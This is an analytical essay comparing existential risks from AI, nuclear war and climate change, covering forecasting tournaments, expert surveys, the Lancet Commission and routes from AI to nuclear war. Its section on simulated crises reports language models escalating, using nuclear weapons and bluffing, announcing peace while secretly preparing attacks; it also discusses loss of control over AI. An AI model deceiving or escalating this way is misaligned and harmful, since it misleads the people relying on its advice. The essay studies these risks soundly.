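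These are good reasons to doubt an explosion, but diminishing returns do not rule one out. Bostrom treats the speed of improvement as the effort applied divided by the difficulty of the next step. Suppose that, as intelligence I rises, effort grows as I^a and difficulty as I^b. The rate of improvement is then proportional to I^(a − b). Growth is exponential if a − b equals 1, explosive if it is greater, and slower than exponential if it is less. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence (a = 1), any rise in difficulty makes growth slower than exponential, as Thorstad expects. But better AIs might also earn the money to run more copies of themselves. If effort then grew as the square of intelligence (a = 2), growth would be explosive as long as b was less than 1. Nobody knows the values of a and b for AI research. Thorstad claims only that the hypothesis lacks support, not that it is impossible.

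The danger over a century doesn't depend on explosive growth either. Growth of 7% a year isn't explosive, but if it lasts a hundred years it comes to a nearly 870-fold increase. Carlsmith's argument also covers systems well short of superintelligence. Thorstad's critique therefore weakens Coxon's warning about the end of this decade more than it would weaken a warning about 2126.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that AI became much better at speeding up AI research within a year. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September, also fears rapid self-improvement. The reported progress makes it harder to argue that the self-improvement loop will never start. But it adds to the effort in Bostrom's fraction and gives little evidence of how fast the difficulty rises, so Thorstad's main point stands.

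### What current methods can do

LeCun doubts that today's methods will produce human-level intelligence. At an event in Seoul in October 2026, he said that outside mathematics and software, current AI only reproduces knowledge people have already accumulated, according to a Korean report, *Yann LeCun: "AI domination of humanity is science fiction"* (Park, 2026). He argued that current AI depends on its training and doesn't understand the physical world well enough, and that matching people would take a new kind of system that grasps its surroundings and predicts what to do next. He also expects progress to come gradually, in one field after another, so that no machine with superhuman powers could suddenly appear.

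Mathematics and software are large exceptions. AI is itself software, so a system that was strong in those two fields and ordinary elsewhere could still help build its successor or break into computers. Progress in these fields in 2026 has clearly weakened the argument, and LeCun's wording allows for it. His point about the physical world has held up better. It also matters more for extinction, because an AI that could not run power stations or mines would have trouble operating without the people who do.

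His argument also covers only a limited period. Even if large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are a dead end, researchers may still find another approach within a hundred years, and LeCun wants them to build the systems he says are missing. A reader could accept everything he says about current AI and still think the risk over the century is substantial.

LeCun believes that developers can adjust language models to withhold dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards AI is safer to develop than jet aircraft. Narayanan and Kapoor, who agree with him about extinction risk, disagree with the first claim. They call training a model to refuse misuse "extremely brittle", because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. They would rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters and checks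 on people who order biological materials.

### Marketing and distraction

Some critics think the warnings serve the companies that issue them. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that doomsday scenarios are "sci-fi" and help AI laboratories recruit. LeCun's advice about predictions of mass unemployment was "Don't listen to CEOs", because they have an interest in making their products sound powerful (Fortune, 2026). The same suspicion applies to warnings of extinction. LeCun worries more, according to El Destape, that big companies will shape the rules to protect themselves from new competitors.

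A motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. Good and Bostrom made the case for AI risk before these companies existed. Several executives have also endorsed slowing development, which makes little sense as marketing unless the slowdown would hurt their rivals more. LeCun has a commercial interest too, because he founded one of the newcomers that such rules might shut out. The marketing argument is a good reason to discount what executives say about their own models. Progress in AI during 2026 neither strengthens nor weakens that argument.

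A related complaint is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future doomsday and wrote, "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive."

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran the experiments between February and June 2024. Participants in the main groups each read five headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read none. The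 researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines increased the rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table gives the change in those ratings compared with the control group. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested.

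| Rating of immediate harms | First measurement | Repeat in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only the impact rating fell, and it did not fall again in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction.

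This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But the participants read five headlines once, so it doesn't show what years of such coverage might do. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make a different criticism, that the extinction message has not produced lasting public engagement. They report that concern about AI rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. LeCun thinks the message does direct harm, and told Axios that it leaves some high-school students depressed (*AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, 2026).

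The experiments also measured concern, while much of the complaint is about money and lawmakers' time. Money given to one cause can't also go to another, even if people can worry about both. Thorstad says belief in a coming singularity helped move charitable giving away from global health and development through effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. That shift would be harmful if the risk is as small as LeCun thinks, though the loss he describes fell on the world's poor, not on efforts to prevent nuclear war or slow climate change.

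## The case that the dangers have to be judged together

Some experts think AI changes the size of the other dangers, so they object to treating AI, nuclear war and climate change as separate causes that compete for the same funds, as the dispute over money does. Angela Kellett, who started out in nuclear non-proliferation, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) that AI has "supercharged" the threat of nuclear weapons. If she is right, a ranking of nuclear war against AI counts some of the same events under both.

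The fullest version of this case is the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026). Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded the organisation in 1945. The Federation held six roundtables for this project, on nuclear command, biology, cyber operations, military uses of AI, AGI, and the links between them, but none on climate change. More than 300 people attended its workshops. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, was its partner and funder.

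The analysis uses a formula common in national security work:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat covers who might do harm and what they can do. Vulnerability is the weakness that lets them succeed, and consequence is the damage that follows. AI could raise all three at once by giving attackers better tools, making defences harder to understand, and leaving less time to contain a failure. Because the formula multiplies the three factors, the risk would nearly double if AI raised each by a quarter (1.25³ ≈ 1.95). The Federation of American Scientists warns against taking the formula literally because the factors affect one another, as when attackers adapt to defences.

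This case doesn't depend on superintelligence. Most of it holds even if AI is the "normal technology" that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, so a reader who agrees with LeCun about machine takeovers could still accept it. Its weakness is that it explains how AI could raise other risks but not by how much.

### Routes from AI to nuclear war

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the report false. The Federation of American Scientists thinks AI could make such judgements harder. Operators often can't trace how a model reached its output, and unfamiliar or corrupted data can produce an error that looks like enemy deception.

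Some invented figures show what an officer in Petrov's position faces. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack on any given day is one in a million. The warning system catches 99% of real attacks, but it also gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. When the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is really under way is

(0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

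An officer who assumed the alarm was false would almost always be right. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, an alarm would still be false about nine times in ten, but officers who had never seen the system fail might believe it was real. This habit of deferring to a machine is called automation bias. Better AI can make it worse because people stop checking.

False information makes an alarm more dangerous, even when the warning system itself is untouched. If forged videos or doctored intelligence convinced leaders that the chance of an attack that day was one in a thousand, the same calculation would give the same alarm about a 91% chance of being real.

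Shorter decision times are a third route. Faster detection and analysis should in principle give leaders more time to think, but the Federation of American Scientists expects competition to use up the minutes saved. If each side believes the other can act immediately, a pause to verify looks like weakness, so leaders consult fewer people and make fewer checks. This is a prediction about how governments will behave, and they could decide to keep the extra time.

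A fourth route is that AI might combine satellite images, radar and sonar to find the weapons that countries hide. Submarines at sea and missiles on moving lorries deter an attack because an enemy can't locate them to destroy them. AI would have to be extremely good at finding them. If a country had ten submarines at sea and its rival had an independent 90% chance of locating each one, the rival would find all ten only 35% of the time. Even at 99% each, the rival would miss at least one submarine in about one attempt in ten, and any submarine it missed could retaliate.

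Fear that AI could find submarines could do damage long before AI could find them reliably. Governments can't inspect a rival's AI, so in a crisis their beliefs about it may matter more than its actual abilities. A government that thought its submarines were exposed might build more warheads, let local commanders fire without permission, or plan to launch as soon as it received warning of an attack. Each of these steps would make an accidental war more likely.

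Conventional fighting could also turn nuclear. If AI chose a command post as a target for conventional bombing, and that post also controlled nuclear forces, the other side might conclude that a nuclear first strike was coming.

Finally, states might fight over AI itself. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a government that expected a rival to gain a permanent lead might try to disrupt the rival's AI infrastructure first. If the rival had nuclear weapons, doing so could start a nuclear war before anyone had built a superintelligence.

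It might seem that fear of a shared disaster would hold such a race back, as fear of nuclear retaliation has helped to prevent war. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would not. A simplified version of the argument has two states racing to deploy AGI. Each thinks it has a 50% chance of working safely, in which case the first to deploy gains 100. If it fails, both lose 1,000. A state that expects its rival to deploy anyway compares

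- deploying first: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −450
- waiting: 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × 1,000 = −500

Deploying first is better by 50. If the loss were a million instead of a thousand, both outcomes would be far worse, but the gap would still be 50, so the size of the disaster doesn't affect the choice. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy regardless. Nuclear deterrence differs because a state that holds its fire can usually expect its rival to do the same. Tan cites another model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states choose before the race begins and can settle on restraint if the expected loss from misaligned AI exceeds the gain from coming first.

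None of these routes requires a machine with authority to launch. The RAND researchers think current safeguards stop AI from causing a launch, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement addresses the least likely danger, a machine launching weapons itself, but not the others, since a president who gives the order personally may still be acting on a false warning. The mechanisms are plausible, and Petrov's case shows that at least one has come close to happening without AI. But there are few, if any, real cases of AI supporting decisions in a nuclear crisis, so nobody can say how much it adds to the danger. AI could even reduce the danger if better sensors gave fewer false alarms and officers kept checking the alarms.

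### Language models in simulated crises

Because there is so little real evidence, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and an early version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each simulation, one model played all eight nations for 14 turns, each representing a day. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict. The nations could send each other private messages and chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. A separate model described the results.

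All five models escalated to some degree, and most did so even in the scenario that began peacefully. They tended to enter arms races, sometimes escalated suddenly, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Some generated justifications for this based on deterrence or striking first.

Those models are now several generations old. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash), although the leading companies have since replaced them too. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. The players led rival nuclear powers and chose from 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, then announced an intended action and secretly chose an actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved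 at the same time. Occasionally the game imitated an accident by replacing a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew it was an accident.

Large-scale nuclear attacks on the enemy's homeland were rare but did happen. Payne found that the taboo against nuclear weapons did not stop the models from escalating. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. In all 21 games, no model chose to give way or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence. The models also bluffed, announcing peaceful intentions while preparing to attack.

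Deadlines sharply changed how often the models won. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games against the other two models, where it often seemed passive, but it won 75% of those with a time limit. Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. With only a dozen such games per model, the exact percentages are unreliable, but reversals this large are still worrying. An official who tested a model in an exercise without time pressure could badly misjudge what it would recommend with an hour left.

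These games are poor predictors of what governments would do, mainly because each government was played by a language model acting alone. A real leader has advisers, generals and allies who can object, and would personally live with the result. The games also had features that may have encouraged aggression. All of Payne's games ended with a winner, 86% of them by knockout, and one of the two countries had a leader described as tolerant of risk. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences, but they caution that the wording of the instructions probably affected the results and that other AI systems might behave differently.

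Comparing the models with people is more useful. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts facing the same imagined crisis between the United States and China. This matters if armed forces use such models as advisers, since tired officials with minutes to decide may simply accept the advice. The games therefore give a good reason to keep today's models away from nuclear decisions, but they are much weaker evidence about the chance of a nuclear war.

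### AI and the climate

The link between AI and climate change is easier to measure. In a 2025 report, *Energy and AI*, the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses in a year. These figures cover all data centres, including those not used for AI, but AI is the main reason for the growth.

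The agency estimated the resulting emissions at about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, rising to 300 million by 2035, or 500 million if AI spreads especially fast. Scientists estimate that every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. At 500 million tonnes a year for 75 years, data centres would add 37.5 billion tonnes and warm the planet by less than 0.02°C. Ten times those emissions would add about 0.17°C, which would be harmful but would not make a survivable climate deadly.

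AI could also cut emissions. It can help grid operators balance wind and solar power, find methane leaks, cut fuel waste in factories and vehicles, and speed up the search for better battery materials. The agency estimated that wide use of existing AI applications could save the equivalent of about 5% of energy-related emissions in 2035, more than three times what data centres would emit. But it saw nothing yet that would ensure such wide use, and cheaper energy services could lead people to use more of them. AI can also help companies find and extract oil and gas.

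So the claim that AI changes the size of the other threats is much stronger for nuclear war than for climate change. Data centres can strain a local grid and delay the closure of a coal plant, but on these figures their emissions barely affect the risk of global catastrophe, let alone extinction. AI would have to transform the whole economy to have a much larger effect, in either direction.

### AI as a protection, and the order of arrival

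AI could make other dangers worse, but it might also reduce them. A safe and very capable system could design vaccines, check that countries keep to arms treaties, or make clean energy cheap. Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the order in which technologies arrive therefore matters. He would prefer superintelligence to arrive before dangerous nanotechnology, because superintelligence could protect people from nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to protect them from superintelligence.

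He also distinguished two kinds of risk. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a certain condition, so each extra year with nuclear arsenals brings another chance of war. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as creating the first superintelligence. Delaying AI may make that transition safer by giving researchers more time to prepare, but it would also leave people exposed to the other dangers for longer.

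Earlier estimates give a rough idea of the trade-off. Ord put the existential risks from nuclear war and climate change at about one in a thousand each over a century, which together is 0.2%, or 0.02% over a ten-year delay. If the risk from AI was 5%, close to Carlsmith's first estimate, the delay would be worthwhile as long as it brought that risk below 4.98%. Engineered pandemics and other dangers would add to the risk of waiting, but making AI even slightly safer could easily outweigh it.

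The answer changes if the aim is to prevent mass death. If the chance of a catastrophic nuclear war were 1% a year, the risk over the next ten years would be about 9.6%, and a safe AI that could prevent the war would be worth having much sooner. But governments would have to use it to prevent war, and an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted could also help one state dominate the rest.

Some technologies could also be developed faster than others. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that protect against them. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a version of this for AI, in which trusted defenders get new capabilities before the public so that they can fix weaknesses first. This would provide some of the protection a superintelligence might offer without waiting for one, although somebody has to decide who counts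 as a trusted defender.

### Counting one war twice

Suppose an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles, a president believes it, and a nuclear war follows. A nuclear specialist would call this a nuclear risk because nuclear weapons caused the deaths, but an AI specialist could just as fairly call it an AI risk because the war would not have happened without the error. The Federation of American Scientists expects this kind of confusion to grow as failures become less "discrete and attributable".

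The problem can reverse a ranking. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity only one of the three events can happen.

| Event | Chance this century |
|---|---|
| Nuclear war in which AI plays no part | 10% |
| Nuclear war that an AI error starts | 5% |
| AI catastrophe without a nuclear war | 8% |

Nuclear war is the larger risk, at 15% to 8%, if the middle row counts as nuclear, but AI is the larger, at 13% to 10%, if the row counts as AI. If specialists in each field count the row as their own, their figures add up to 28%, although the true chance of a catastrophe is 23%.

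One remedy is to estimate how much the total would fall if a danger disappeared. It would fall by 15 points without nuclear weapons and by up to 13 without AI. The AI figure could be lower because some of the crises in the middle row might have led to war anyway. If that were true of two of the five points, removing AI would lower the total by only 11. The two figures overlap, which is a problem only if someone adds them together. They are more useful to a government than a ranking, since a safer warning system would reduce the risk in the middle row whether that risk was labelled AI or nuclear.

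For the risk of extinction, it may hardly matter whether a nuclear war started by an AI error is counted as a nuclear danger or an AI danger. Suppose, as in the invented examples at the start, that a nuclear war had a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone and an AI catastrophe had a one in five chance. A war started by an AI error would then add 0.005 percentage points to the risk of extinction, while other AI catastrophes would add 1.6. AI would rank first either way, unless nuclear war was far more likely to kill everyone than these figures assume.

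## What experts and forecasters estimate

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to estimate how likely these dangers are. About half the participants were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-term questions. As a group, the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

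Two older sets of estimates also cover both dangers. Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg ran a survey in 2008, and Ord published his personal judgements in 2020. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, lists both sets for comparison.

| Who and when | Outcome | By | AI | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, 2008 | Extinction | 2100 | 5% | 1% |
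| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 2120 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Global catastrophe | 2100 | 2.13% | 4% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% | 0.074% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Global catastrophe | 2100 | 12% | 8% |
| Specialists, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% | 0.55% |

The tournament figures are medians. "Specialists" means AI experts for the estimates about AI and nuclear experts for those about nuclear war. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to fewer than 5,000 people.

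The AI figures are now dated, because the tournament's forecasters stopped updating their estimates on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Ord's 10% also covers more outcomes than the tournament's 0.38%, because an existential catastrophe need not involve extinction. The tournament asked only about deaths, so a machine takeover that killed nobody would not count.

Ord gave climate change the same 0.1% as nuclear war. Nine climate experts took part in the tournament, but Hadshar's list of its forecasts by cause doesn't include climate change.

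### How the tournament worked

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, found that a small fraction of forecasters predict much better than most people and sometimes beat specialists. The tournament included 89 of these superforecasters and 80 experts. According to Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast*, 32 of the experts worked on AI, 12 on nuclear weapons and 12 on biological risks, and 15 studied threats to humanity in general.

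The superforecasters and experts first made forecasts alone, for dates from 2024 to 2100. Next they joined teams of only superforecasters or only experts, where they read one another's forecasts and voted on the most informative comments, with prizes of $1,000 for the best. The organisers then formed mixed teams, which wrote up their reasoning on a shared website. Finally, each team read another team's write-up and could change its forecasts.

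The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so they scored forecasts for distant dates with a method called reciprocal scoring. Each person also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and closer predictions earned higher scores. The hope is that anyone who has to predict the answers of careful people will think carefully too. But the method rewards people for knowing what the group thinks, and the group may be wrong. The superforecasters scored better than the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar suggests that this may be because superforecasters are a small social group who often discuss forecasts with each other.

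People with high reciprocal scores tended to give lower risks. Among the 16 superforecasters in the top fifth, the median chance of extinction by AI was 0.088%, about a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. Among the five AI experts in the top fifth, it was 0.24%, less than a tenth of the 3% median for all AI experts. If reciprocal scoring is reliable, these results are a reason to worry less about AI. However, five people are too few for a firm conclusion, and nobody has shown that the method identifies accurate forecasts of events decades away.

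Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over four months of debate, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

### Why the ranking reverses

Dividing each group's chance of extinction by its chance of a catastrophe gives a rough idea of how deadly it expected that catastrophe to be:

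- nuclear war, superforecasters: 0.074 / 4 ≈ 2%
- AI, superforecasters: 0.38 / 2.13 ≈ 18%
- nuclear war, nuclear experts: 0.55 / 8 ≈ 7%
- AI, AI experts: 3 / 12 = 25%

These are ratios of medians, so they may not match any one person's view. Still, both groups expected far more survivors from a nuclear catastrophe than from an AI one. Some forecasters pointed out that a war between great powers would mostly hit the Northern Hemisphere, and that there would be little reason to bomb the Arctic tundra or isolated Pacific islands. Others doubted that an AI would bother to kill millions of people in remote places, although it might do so as a side effect, for example by changing the climate to suit its machines.

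Respondents to the 2008 survey gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would kill a billion people and the same chance that it would cause human extinction. They seem to have assumed that an AI capable of killing a billion people would always go on to kill everyone.

In the specialists' estimates, AI comes first for both outcomes. But each group of specialists was judging the danger they had chosen to work on, so self-selection may have raised their figures. It seems to have made little difference for nuclear catastrophe, since experts from other fields also gave a median of 8%.

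The date matters as much as the outcome. The table gives the tournament's forecasts for earlier years.

| Outcome | Superforecasters: nuclear | Superforecasters: AI | Nuclear experts: nuclear | AI experts: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.5% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 1.83% | 0.73% | 3.4% | 5% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.001% | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.12% | 1.1% |

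Superforecasters thought nuclear war was fifty times as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2030, and ten times as likely to cause extinction. This makes sense, since nuclear warheads already existed and the AI they were worried about did not. In their forecasts for 2050, AI was the more likely cause of extinction, but nuclear war was still the more likely cause of a catastrophe.

The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mostly about what would happen after powerful AI arrived, rather than how soon it would arrive. A survey after the tournament asked both groups to assume that AGI, defined as cheap AI able to replace human labour fully, would arrive by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters',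 down from about nine times. The survey did not define "extinction", so the comparison is approximate.

The participants also said how they would divide money and researchers' time among efforts to prevent these catastrophes. Across three versions of the question, both groups gave AI the largest share, with one exception. When the superforecasters answered for the second time how they would divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on these dangers, they put nuclear war first. Hadshar suggests they may have thought that work on AI risk needed less money in total than work on nuclear war, but was further from having enough. Someone could therefore think nuclear war is the more likely catastrophe and still give the next $10,000 to AI safety.

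### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

In October 2026, a commission set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published a comparison of 17 threats, ranging from pandemics to smoking. According to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, the commission's 35 members found that nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI could cause extinction. Climate change was among the other 15 threats, which were not put in that category.

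The Commission's term "malicious use" also includes "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence", according to a passage quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*. The category therefore covers both terrorists who use AI to design a pathogen and an AI that turns against humanity, so the Commission's result can't show which is worse. An editorial published with the analysis called the likelihood of both AI and nuclear catastrophe low.

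The Commission compared the threats using the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes the measure as the expected loss between 2025 and 2100 that action could avoid, which is the difference between a plausible worst and a plausible best scenario. Asianet Newsable's *Global Health Review Flags Seventeen Growing Threats That Could Shape Humanity’s Future* puts the avoidable loss from climate change at 1.89 billion DALYs, based on holding warming to about 1.8°C instead of 4.4°C. That figure excludes any harm from the first 1.8°C of warming.

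The figure for AI is 10.4 billion years, more than five times as much. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja może unicestwić ludzkość. Alarmujący raport „The Lancet”* lists higher figures for obesity (23.1 billion), poor education (16.1 billion) and income inequality (13.8 billion). CNN describes the losses from AI and obesity as about the same, which doesn't fit these numbers. For nuclear war, the Polish newspaper gives about 133 million immediate deaths. If each victim would otherwise have had 40 more healthy years, the loss would be about 5.3 billion years, roughly half the figure for AI, not counting later deaths from starvation.

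A threat to everyone's life can rank below obesity because expected DALYs don't distinguish a small chance of losing everyone from a certainty of losing a few per cent. Suppose all 8 billion people alive had an average of 40 healthy years ahead of them. Extinction would destroy 320 billion years of healthy life, so a 3% chance of it would count as an expected loss of 9.6 billion years. A disaster certain to kill 240 million people would give the same figure. Expected DALYs also leave out everyone who would have been born after 2100, and the loss of those people is the main reason Bostrom and Ord treat extinction as worse than any other disaster.

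The estimates also rest on very different evidence. Doctors have decades of records on obesity, while the AI figure is theoretical because no global malicious AI event has happened. According to CNN, the forecasters who worked with the Commission disagreed widely on the chance of an AI catastrophe. A related editorial in *The Lancet* says the Commission does not aim to rank the threats, and on this evidence it would be unwise to use its figures that way. The Commission's distinction between two possible causes of extinction and the other fifteen threats is more useful than the order of the totals.

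### Surveys of AI researchers, and of AI

More people have answered surveys about AI alone. In the best known, the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question, which 1,321 of them answered, asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very large numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

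The difference between that 5% and the 3% from the tournament's AI experts doesn't show that researchers had become more worried. The survey question has no end date and includes disempowerment, both of which should raise the estimate. It also doesn't mention nuclear war or climate change, so the result cannot show how AI researchers rank the three risks.

Julian Kauk, a researcher at the University of Jena, put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. In 88% of the answers, the model named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. More expensive models gave higher estimates, with a typical answer of about 7% at the cheap end of the price range and 13% at the expensive end.

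Kauk thinks the models' answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained the models to respond. The models' training data probably included the published surveys, and 18% of their explanations referred to polls, experts or forecasters, so the answers are not 241 extra expert opinions, or a confession. The models agree closely partly because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, which smooths out chance variation, but had only one answer from each researcher. Anyone who asks a chatbot for the risk will probably get a figure near 10%, which wrongly suggests a consensus among people.

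### How the question and the audience change the answer

How a catastrophe is defined can change an estimate more than any evidence does. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a June 2026 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The tournament's AI experts had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the same year at 0.35%.

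Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions of "catastrophe". The MIT study's threshold was a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, while the tournament's was about 800 million deaths. Carlsmith estimates that a trillion dollars of damage equals about six Hurricane Katrinas, and by that measure a single Katrina would have met the MIT threshold. The study gives good reason to expect serious harm from AI within a few years, but hardly any evidence about extinction.

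Estimates also depend on how people are asked to answer. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages. It was several hundred thousand times lower, about 1 in 15 million, when they answered in odds and were given examples of very unlikely events. People used to working with probabilities would probably shift less, but the tournament did not test this on its own participants, who had also read a list of earlier AI estimates in which 5% appeared repeatedly.

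About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a prominent cause, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The "AI experts" in the tournament therefore cannot be taken to represent everyone who works on AI. This doesn't make them wrong, since people may join the movement because they have studied the danger.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an extreme case, a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 where Nate Soares argued that superintelligence would kill everyone. The survey used the AI Impacts question with an added instruction to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate rose from about 50%, already ten times the figure for AI researchers,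 to about 70%.

The jump in the median makes the talk look more persuasive than it was. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only move in large steps, and 61% of the audience did not change their answer. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The people who knew least changed their estimates most, with nine of the 15 who had little prior knowledge raising theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. People who buy a book about extinction, or go to hear its author, are also a poor sample of the wider public.

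### A record of zero

Forecasters of extinction never find out whether they were right, so they cannot correct themselves as weather forecasters do every day. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies slow feedback on accuracy and a lack of good short-term stand-ins for distant outcomes as obstacles. Superforecasters earned their reputation on political and economic questions that were mostly settled soon afterwards, and there is little evidence that their skill extends to questions about technology or to forecasts for 2100.

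Nuclear war seems to offer a better record, but forecasters could not agree on how to read it. No nuclear attack has killed a tenth of humanity, so the usual method of starting from how often something has happened gives zero. Some participants turned to a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in n years, and each year carries the same independent risk, its yearly chance is probably (with about 95% confidence) below 3/n. In 2022 there had been 77 years without a nuclear catastrophe, so the limit was 3/77, or about 3.9% a year. Over the 78 years to 2100, that would come to

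1 − (1 − 0.039)^78 ≈ 96%

The peaceful record is compatible with a risk this century of anywhere from nearly zero to 96%, and the superforecasters' 4% depends mostly on judgement.

Other forecasters tried to estimate the risk of nuclear catastrophe by counting near misses. The Lancet Commission found 21 involving nuclear weapons between 1948 and 2010. If each had an independent 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would have done so was about 19%. At 0.1% each, it was about 2%. Nobody can measure how close each near miss came to catastrophe, so these probabilities are guesses.

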